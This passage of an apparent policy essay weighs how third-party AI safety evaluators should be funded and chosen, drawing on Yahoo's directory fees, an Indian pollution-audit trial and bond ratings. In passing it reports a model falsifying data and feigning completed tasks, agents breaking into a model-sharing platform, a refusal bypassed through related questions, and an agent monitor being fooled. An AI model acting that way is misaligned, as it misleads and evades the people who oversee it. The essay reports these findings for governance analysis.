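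SecureBio also accepts funding that Apollo's rule would probably exclude. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, gave SecureBio's detection division $17.2 million. *Building a three day early warning* explains that the grant can pay only for detection work, and that SecureBio's AI evaluation team has its own leadership and budget. Whether Apollo's rule covers such a grant depends on whether the foundation and the company count as one organisation. FAR.AI's limit on income from developers explicitly includes money from charities acting on their behalf.

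That limit is 10% of FAR.AI's total annual revenue. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and to say whether a piece of research is independent or draws on paid work. Transluce, another evaluator, gets about 20% of its funding from earned revenue and wants to build that into a sustainable business. It tells donors that their money will help it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge".

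OpenAI's account of the arrangement largely agrees with the evaluators'. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. OpenAI's assessors have included Irregular, a security company that published an assessment of GPT-5.

Apollo, SecureBio and FAR.AI do not give prices in their policies. This may be partly because OpenAI's contracts, in the excerpts it has published, make the terms of the agreement confidential. A Yahoo applicant could at least see that a competitor was paying the same $299. Without prices, readers of an evaluation cannot tell whether the fee was a small part of the evaluator's income or most of it.

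### The next contract

Even if a developer owes the fee whatever the result, it can still decide after reading the report whether to hire the same evaluator again. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an assessor may come to rely too heavily on regular contracts from one company. This can happen even if no contract makes payment depend on the result.

The arithmetic is similar to Yahoo's renewals, except that an evaluator may be rehired after a harsh report, while a rejected site could never renew. Suppose that a developer rehires an evaluator with probability *p* after a mild report and *q* after a harsh one, and that all later reports are mild. Once rehired, the evaluator gets an average of 1 / (1 − *p*) more contracts, including the new one. A harsh report therefore leaves it with (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *p*) fewer fees in expected future income than a mild one would. The probabilities below are invented.

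| Chance of rehire after a mild report | Chance after a harsh report | Expected cost of a harsh report, in fees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 60% | 3 |
| 90% | 0% | 9 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.2 |

An evaluator has the most to lose from slightly annoying a developer that hires it regularly. A drop of ten percentage points in the chance of rehire costs the evaluator a whole fee if the developer would otherwise almost certainly return, but only a fifth of a fee if its return was already uncertain.

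An evaluator hired for each model release also faces this decision more often than Yahoo's customers faced theirs. Apollo Research's list of evaluations dates its work on OpenAI's GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 18 November, 103 days later. At that pace, the evaluator would collect the nine future fees in the fourth row in about two and a half years, whereas Yahoo would have waited nine years for nine renewals.

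The calculation shows why an evaluator might soften a report, but it isn't evidence that any has done so. An evaluator can only guess at *p* and *q*, and a developer may value a critical report that helps it fix a fault. Kaufman worries less about explicit demands than about "a subtle drift towards being more generous". Even the people involved would find such a drift hard to detect.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise a client without losing it. Kaufman writes that SecureBio's evaluators published serious concerns about GPT-5.5 while the OpenAI Foundation was still considering SecureBio's $17.2 million grant. On several tests, the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the information by answering a closely related one. SecureBio still got the grant, and it later assessed another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release.

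Apollo Research has also published unwelcome findings. It reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and pretended to have completed tasks. In 2026, Apollo announced a pilot in which six of its staff would work inside OpenAI. But Apollo had concluded that the model was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming, so OpenAI had little reason to delay the release. A harder test would be whether a paid evaluator still got the next contract after reporting that a model was too dangerous to release.

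### Replies to the objection

Defenders of fees can answer that an evaluator's reputation is worth more than any one contract. An evaluator that people suspect of selling approval has little to offer even to developers, who are paying for a finding that others will believe. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* applies this argument to individual experts. The company uses no anonymous raters and calls its experts' public standing a "structural safeguard" because they have spent decades building it.

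Yahoo also had a reputation to protect, and anyone who followed a link to a poor site could see that the editors had made a bad choice. Readers of an AI evaluation usually cannot repeat the tests, and a missed hazard may come to light only after an accident, or never. Concern for reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard for evaluations than it was for listings, unless other experts can check the work.

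An evaluator can also protect itself by spreading its income across several clients. Yahoo could lose any one site owner's $299 without noticing, so no particular customer could put much pressure on it. It still had a reason to accept more sites in general, because every acceptance could bring renewals. AI evaluators have far fewer clients. Apollo lists work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but if all three paid it equally, losing one would still cost it a third of its income from them. The others might also hesitate to hire an evaluator that had embarrassed a competitor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

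Income from sources other than developers is safer. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and will spend three years developing biological evaluations for the European Commission. *Apollo Research general support* records that Apollo received $2,178,700 in general support from the same funder under its former name, Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI's 10% limit is the strictest of these protections, because FAR.AI could lose every developer at once and keep at least nine-tenths of its revenue. But the limit means that FAR.AI must raise at least $9 elsewhere for every $1 it earns from developers. Evaluators that adopted the same limit could not use fees to pay for most of their work, although doing so was one of the main reasons for charging.

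Long fixed contracts would let an evaluator publish several reports before the developer could replace it. If a contract covered ten model releases, the evaluator could criticise the first one without risking the next nine fees. The pressure would return near the end of the contract, when another ten fees would depend on renewal. Koivula and Tlaie would limit this by rotating assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. An evaluator that knows its contract cannot be renewed has no reason to please the developer in its last report, unless its staff hope for jobs there.

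Yahoo's one-time fee had worked like a permanent contract, because an accepted site owed nothing more. The annual fee removed that protection.

Published methods make a softened verdict easier to detect. SecureBio promises to disclose which tests it ran, with what settings and on which version of the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes reporting principles intended to make results easier to interpret and compare. With enough detail, another team could repeat some of the tests once the model was on sale and compare conclusions. But SecureBio keeps some test questions private and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass. Outsiders may also lack access to versions without safeguards, which evaluators need to measure a model's underlying abilities.

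Yahoo offered only part of this openness. Site owners knew the general reasons for rejection, and anyone could visit an accepted site and judge whether it deserved to be listed. But Yahoo did not publish its rejections, so outsiders could not compare how it treated customers with how it treated everyone else.

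## The case for taking no money from the developer under review

Nobody could check whether Yahoo's editors went easier on paying sites than on free ones. METR avoids that question by relying on donors and taking no money from the companies whose AI systems it evaluates. It doesn't lose a customer if a developer dislikes a report, and readers of a mild report don't have to wonder whether the developer paid for it.

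### What a reviewer gains by refusing fees

An evaluator that charges developers nothing can publish a harsh report without risking future fees. The developer may still cut off access to its unreleased systems, but the evaluator can keep paying its staff and testing products that anyone can buy.

Refusing fees also makes reassuring reports more believable. When an evaluator is paid by the developer, a clean report is harder to believe than a damaging one, because the fee gave the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Suppose one new system in five has a serious hazard, and a careful evaluator finds nine in ten of these hazards and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the system has a serious hazard is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%.

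Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator would leave out a hazard it had found because the developer was paying. This reader would expect reports to miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% of hazards, and the chance of a hazard after a clean report would rise to 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.80), or about 8.5%. These numbers are invented, but the increase depends only on the reader's suspicion, so even an honest evaluator's clean reports would be less convincing if it charged developers fees.

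Donations also let an evaluator study subjects that no developer would pay it to study. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. Companies that sell such tools had little reason to commission the trial.

### METR's rules on money

In late November 2026, METR still stated that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Curi (2026) had reported the same position in September in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. METR has kept to this while working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

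METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a research organisation, including about $17 million for METR. METR's other supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR lists two exceptions to its reliance on donations: it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and it uses a significant quantity of free tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers measure and price the use of their models) from developers.

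METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy for its staff. It tries to remove conflicts and promises to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a critical essay on evaluators' funding, quotes the policy's test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. The standard is demanding, but METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

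Other evaluators have not agreed to go as far. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published an open letter in September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed. Under its conditions, evaluators who work inside a developer should not be owned or governed by frontier companies, accept any reward that depends on their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with those companies. The word "other" seems to allow a fee for the evaluation itself, such as the one Apollo Research charges.

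### Transluce and gifts from developers' employees

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept funding from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, though no developer has yet paid it for one. No funder may control what Transluce publishes or forbid it to study a subject, and Transluce must disclose each year what share of its revenue comes from these sources. Yahoo never marked which sites had paid, but Transluce will disclose when a developer pays for an evaluation and require the developer to do so too, even when the developer is using the result to satisfy a regulator.

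In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. METR's old limit would have allowed this combined 38%, but its present rule would not. Under the present rule, Transluce would have had to raise 61% more from other sources to end the year with the same revenue.

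An employee's gift puts less pressure on an evaluator than a company's fee does. Anthropic cannot cancel a donation that one of its engineers makes from savings, and some of these donors presumably want their employer to face more scrutiny. But employees who own shares can give more when their company does well. If Anthropic employees' shares lost half their value and the employees' gifts fell in proportion, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue. One critical report is unlikely to lower a share price that much. The connection would matter more if Transluce found a hazard serious enough to stop a major release.

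### Hiring without fees

The main drawback of METR's position is that it makes hiring harder. Without fees, METR relies on donors to help it compete with the "skyrocketing comp" that Barnes said AI companies were offering. She said the main constraint on publishing more and better research was the difficulty of adding excellent researchers and engineers.

A shortage of staff can cancel the benefit of refusing fees if it makes an evaluator miss more hazards. In the invented example above, the reader expected the paid evaluator to miss or conceal 37% of hazards. An unpaid evaluator that concealed nothing but overlooked 40% because it had too few specialists would be a slightly worse guide.

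METR's position has improved since Barnes wrote. Its *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors' support and strong interest from candidates for a round of hiring between March and June that brought in researchers from leading doctoral programmes. METR also made some of its best infrastructure contractors permanent employees. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but these exclude company shares, which a non-profit cannot offer. METR does not publish how many candidates turn it down for a developer. Still, donations have so far paid for more than a token staff.

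They are less likely to be able to pay for an evaluation of every developer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain it. This is too pessimistic about what a small team can find. METR's spring 2026 risk report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and drew on access to their most capable internal models. With modest effort, one METR researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing software for monitoring AI agents during that work, and METR published the result. But the report covered only four companies, and such reports have to be repeated as the models change.

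Fees would bring in more money but not necessarily more experts, since the same few specialists would still be choosing between working for evaluators and developers. Fees would, however, let income grow with the number of developers that want a review, which donations do not do automatically. Yahoo had the same difficulty with its free queue, but it was trying to answer every applicant, while METR can choose a few important projects and turn down the rest.

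Donors may also leave whole subjects unfunded. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, a risk that many of this field's donors care about greatly. A group that tests for errors in medical advice, for example, might have to find different donors or charge for its work.

In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI said it charged because free work subsidises private companies. This reason applies most clearly when the developer gets private advice. A published report is also useful to regulators, customers and competitors, so donors can reasonably regard it as a public service, even if the developer learns from it too.

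### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Critics argue that METR has moved the conflict of interest from its customers to its donors. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell paid for the organisations that judged oil companies, and whether placing a charity in between would reassure anyone. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on independence lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

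SE Gyges makes a more specific allegation about METR and Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges writes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and he suspects an understanding that the money would end up at METR. He admits that he can't prove this, and accepts that METR has mostly cut its earlier ties to Coefficient Giving, which had supported the organisation METR split off from.

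If the account of the RAND grant is right, some of METR's money came, through Coefficient Giving and RAND, from people who would gain from Anthropic's success. That is a reason to want fuller disclosure, but it doesn't show that anyone at either organisation tried to influence an assessment, and neither critic identifies a finding that METR changed to please a donor. An investor who wanted a milder report would have to work through both organisations, whereas a client could hire a different evaluator next time. Still, METR's staff may know where the money came from, and could take care not to offend those investors without being asked.

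METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees may not cover donations made through pooled funds. METR accepts grants from such funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy. If an Anthropic employee gave to one and its managers independently chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift. No public evidence shows that this has happened. METR could find out by asking the funds how much of their money comes from frontier companies' staff.

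Charging fees would not solve the donor problem. Apollo Research and SecureBio both charge developers, and both have received grants from Coefficient Giving. An evaluator that takes both fees and donations has to manage both conflicts of interest, so the donor objection is no reason to prefer such an evaluator to METR. The objection does support taking money from people with no stake in the industry, or from governments, though a government may have its own interest in how its country's AI companies fare.

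Donors' biases are also harder to predict. A donor who has invested in Anthropic might like a mild report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI, while a donor who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might be more impressed by alarming findings about both. METR's spring 2026 report would not have suited either donor perfectly. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. But it found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

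### Free tokens and computing

SE Gyges also objects that METR refuses cash but accepts tokens, the main product developers sell. He thinks METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, though he is sure it never would. He gives no calculation, and METR does not publish the value of the tokens it uses.

A tester has to run a model to test it, so giving an outsider access involves some free use. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and if it bought them at the normal price, large sums from its donors would go to the companies under review. However, METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several developers gave it continuing free access even when it was not evaluating anything for them. Free use beyond evaluations is closer to a gift, and continuing access is a larger benefit than access for a single review.

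Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Yahoo's surfers never needed such help because looking at a website cost them almost nothing.

Evaluators could reduce the problem by accepting free tokens only for testing the model under review, buying the tokens they need for everything else, and publishing the market value of what they accept. Readers could then compare the value of the gift with the evaluator's budget, which they can't do if the gift is described only as "significant".

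### The Open Directory and its volunteer editors

The Open Directory, a rival of Yahoo, had volunteer editors and charged nobody. Site owners could not pay for a faster answer. Beanstalk's *Major Internet Directories*, a 2005 guide from a firm that helped websites rank higher in search engines, warned that a listing could take months. It advised owners who had heard nothing after eight weeks to email the category's editor or try another category. Yahoo's free queue could be about as slow.

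The same guide directed site owners to the Open Directory if they wanted to submit to AltaVista, Excite or Lycos, so one slow volunteer could delay a site's entry to several services.

The guide also mentions "rumors" that editors worked on their own sites' categories and kept competitors out. Beanstalk named no editor, category or rejected site to support these allegations, and its income came from site owners, who might easily suspect a rival when a backlog or a poor site was the true cause of a delay or rejection. The allegations can't be used to estimate how common such favouritism was, if it happened at all.

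The suspicion was plausible, though, because an unpaid editor needs some other reason to do the work. A volunteer who sorts florists' websites may well be a florist, who can tell a real shop from an empty page but also gains if a competitor's site never appears. Abolishing fees does not remove this conflict of interest.

AI evaluators have a similar problem with personal ties. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left for METR. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre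 with some of them. He argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's refusal of fees doesn't address this criticism, but its reasonable-person test can, if staff with close ties step aside or readers learn enough about those ties to discount their work. Bak-Coleman thinks the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is too weak here, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. But stricter rules would shrink the supply of evaluators. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. The Open Directory could have barred florists from editing the florists' category, but it might not have found anyone else willing to edit it.

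## The case for letting developers pay but not choose the evaluator

A site owner who paid Yahoo for a review could not choose which editor carried it out. Many owners would have liked to, since some editors were more forgiving than others. AI developers usually choose their evaluators, and can choose different ones next time. On a third view of who should pay, this power to hire and dismiss does more harm than the fee. If so, developers can go on paying for evaluations as long as somebody else chooses the evaluator.

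### How choice can distort results

Letting a developer choose among evaluators can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest and earns the same fee whatever it finds. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a hazard, and their misses are independent. If a developer hires one evaluator and publishes the report, the hazard stays hidden 30% of the time. If it secretly hires three and publishes only the mildest report, the hazard stays hidden whenever any of them misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

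The numbers are invented and aren't evidence that any developer has done this. But outsiders would struggle to notice if one did because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers sometimes don't disclose who evaluated their systems.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study of environmental auditors in India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain that when clients choose their own auditors, an audit firm has a reason to build a reputation for leniency, which can win it work from other companies too. In the earlier arithmetic of repeat contracts, a harsh report cost an evaluator money because it lowered the chance of rehire from *p* to *q*. If someone other than the developer assigns the work without regard to past verdicts, *p* equals *q* and that cost is zero, even if the developer still pays.

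Refusing fees does not remove the developer's choice, since OpenAI still had to agree to let Transluce's unpaid assessors in.

### Ways to separate payment from choice

With pooled payment, developers pay into a common fund and someone else pays the evaluators from it. A developer that dislikes a report can't withhold the money. But if the developer still chooses who evaluates its systems, it can steer the fund's money towards lenient evaluators, so pooling alone does little. Yahoo's arrangement was roughly the opposite, because site owners paid the editors' employer directly but could not choose their editors.

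A regulator could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer by picking one itself or by drawing lots. If it picks, it can match evaluators to risks, for example by sending biologists to test a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but evaluators may then try to please the regulator. Drawing lots avoids this but may select a team without the right skills. The regulator could combine the two methods by deciding who is qualified and then drawing lots among them.

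A fixed fee stops developers from rewarding a favoured evaluator with a generous contract, and it stops evaluators from undercutting each other by doing less work. The fee has to be high enough to cover careful testing, or evaluators will test less carefully.

Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation, which limits repeat contracts. American lawmakers considered it for company auditors before they passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to accounting scandals. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the securities regulator testified in favour, but the final law did not require it. Even with rotation, an evaluator about to leave one developer may want to look agreeable to the next.

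Repeat checks make leniency risky for the evaluator. If a second reviewer repeats 20% of evaluations and finds 90% of the hazards concealed in them, each concealment has an 18% chance of coming to light. An evaluator that concealed one hazard in each of five reports would have a 63% chance of being exposed at least once, since 1 − 0.82⁵ is about 0.63. This deters concealment only if the evaluator would lose something when exposed, such as its licence or future assignments.

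Governments could also pay for evaluations out of taxes. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that public budgets can shrink, and that a government institute that did all the work could become a "single point of failure". Taxpayers would also bear the cost, which is a reason to prefer a levy on developers.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence for changing how companies hire their reviewers comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm then reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

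Gujarat's rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

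The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw by the researchers |
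| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Average payment per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Share of readings repeated to monitor auditors | None | 20% |
| Readings wrongly reported as within the legal limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat checks without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, measured by how close their readings came to the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

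The table compares error rates for the two groups of plants near the end of the second year, when the colleges checked a sample from each. Under the existing system, the auditors reported 84.5% of readings within the limit, while the colleges found 55.7%. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 81%.

The auditors seem to have falsified reports most often by putting pollution just below the limit, where it would attract little attention. For airborne particles such as dust and soot, auditors under the existing system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Under the new system the auditors put 39% there and the colleges 14%, so some false reporting probably continued.

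Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them. This is the trial's most useful result for the argument about choice, because it shows that the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

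Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the existing system. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.) The improvement was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think the improvement was concentrated among the dirtiest plants because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants under the existing system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

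The trial does not show how much of this came from changing who paid. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Some of the evidence suggests that the checks and accuracy bonuses mattered. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend at other plants, when the bonuses began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the existing system after a recent check on one of their clients there, even though those plants still chose and paid them.

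Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent them. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

The central fund also differed from the pooled payment that reformers might want for AI, because the researchers raised the money and plants under the new system did not pay for their own audits. Plants might have found it easier to influence a fund that depended on their contributions. The trial therefore supports taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, as part of a package of changes, but it did not test whether the plant could safely go on paying.

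Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits, mostly through cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A 1974 change in the bond market offers closer evidence of how payment affects ratings, though it too involved more than a change in who paid. Bonds are loans that investors can trade, and rating agencies grade them by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the issuers, the companies that borrow by selling bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

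*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, Moody's gave the higher ratings. After S&P began charging them too, in 1974, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The comparison addresses the possibility that companies had simply become safer borrowers, since a real change in safety should have affected both agencies' ratings.

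S&P raised its ratings by about a fifth of a category on average. The increase lowered issuers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved them an average of $51,000 a year in 1974 money. This implies a loan of about $51 million.

Jiang and colleagues (2012) found that S&P's ratings increased only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to earn, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. This pattern makes a conflict of interest a more plausible explanation than a general change in S&P's methods. The comparison depends on Moody's having kept its standards steady, since stricter ratings from Moody's would also have narrowed the gap between the two agencies.

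Ratings can be higher without being less accurate. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) argues that issuers shared more private information with agencies they paid. Bonsall found that the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. These agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. However, an agency could gain better information about most companies and still be too generous to its best customers.

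More recent evidence doesn't clearly favour either source of income. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and at best equally accurate. Differences between agencies can evidently outweigh the effect of who pays them.

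None of these studies tested a system in which issuers paid but could not choose the agency. When S&P began charging issuers, it also gave them bargaining power over its income, and Jiang and colleagues think this explains the higher ratings. A comparison by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, is consistent with that explanation. The gap between an issuer-paid agency's ratings and an investor-paid one's was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

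Bonsall's result points to a risk in assigning evaluators to AI developers. A company may talk more freely to a reviewer it hired than to one a regulator imposed. An assigned evaluator would need a legal right to the information that developers now share by agreement. Otherwise, it might be more independent but know less.

### Proposals for AI

Brundage and colleagues do not think paying an evaluator regardless of the result is enough to protect its independence. In January 2026 they called for urgent research on other ways to pay evaluators, and for progress by the end of the year. Their options include a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

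The levy could be small. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the British government's AI Security Institute at £66 million. A 0.1% levy on £66 billion of combined developer revenue would raise the same amount. However, a developer that supplied most of the money could threaten to lobby against the levy, so the rate should not be open to renegotiation after every unwelcome report.

Brundage and colleagues are particularly interested in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer has good reason to hire a strict evaluator for accidents that its policy would cover, but much less reason to care about damage beyond the policy's limit. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, an accident that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. Insurers could therefore be better at choosing evaluators for everyday failures than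 for catastrophes.

Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least ten to meet a 10% limit, which is difficult with so few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could find other kinds of customers.

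To supervise the evaluators, they propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and it might check an audit by having a second evaluator repeat it with the same access, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. But companies whose auditors the American board inspects still hire those auditors themselves, so a similar body for AI would punish bad work but still let developers choose their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues hope that standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

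Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies act as brokers. A government institute could negotiate with a developer on an evaluator's behalf, for example over the evaluator's access to a model. They think this could make evaluators less dependent on contracts with developers, and it would let officials see what those contracts contain. They do not say that the broker should choose the evaluator, though an official who negotiates the contract would be well placed to do so.

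Their memo is mainly about who should design the tests, a choice that developers can also use to their advantage. They recommend that government bodies themselves design tests of whether a model could give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may require classified information. For tests that need only unclassified biology, they suggest public funding for several outside groups, and perhaps a legal duty on developers to produce tests that others can verify. A developer that must use somebody else's test has less room to pick an easy one, even if its own staff run it.

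### Who chooses under existing rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice of evaluator largely to developers. Signing it is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who comply with it are presumed to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models so the evaluators can help monitor those models after release. Signatories must also publish their standards for selecting evaluators.

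An evaluator with free access still needs funding from a donor, a government or a paying client, which may be the developer. The published standards could embarrass a developer that turned away a well-qualified critic, but they don't give the critic a right to the work.

Brundage and colleagues note that the Code also requires independent evaluations only as far as signatories can find qualified assessors. Developers do the searching themselves, and a shortage of evaluators can excuse them from the requirement. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

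American law came closer to taking the choice of evaluator away in credit ratings. After the 2008 financial crisis, Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system for assigning rating agencies to structured finance products, which are securities built from bundles of loans such as mortgages. According to the SEC, the section then called for rules that would prevent issuers from choosing the agency, to the extent that the SEC judged such rules necessary or appropriate. Issuers could still have paid for the ratings under those rules.

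The SEC was slow to act. When its staff reported in December 2012, more than two years after the law passed, issuers were still choosing who rated their products. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), the staff wanted more research before the agency decided how to proceed. The law firm Orrick reported that the staff had considered an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme and other ways of paying the agencies. The staff recommended a meeting at which supporters and critics could discuss all three.

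### Scarce evaluators, secrets and pressure on the regulator

A lottery needs enough qualified entrants. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more volunteered for the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable AI systems. They also specialise, so Apollo's experts on deception could not simply swap assignments with SecureBio's biologists. If only one team can do a particular test, the lottery will always select that team.

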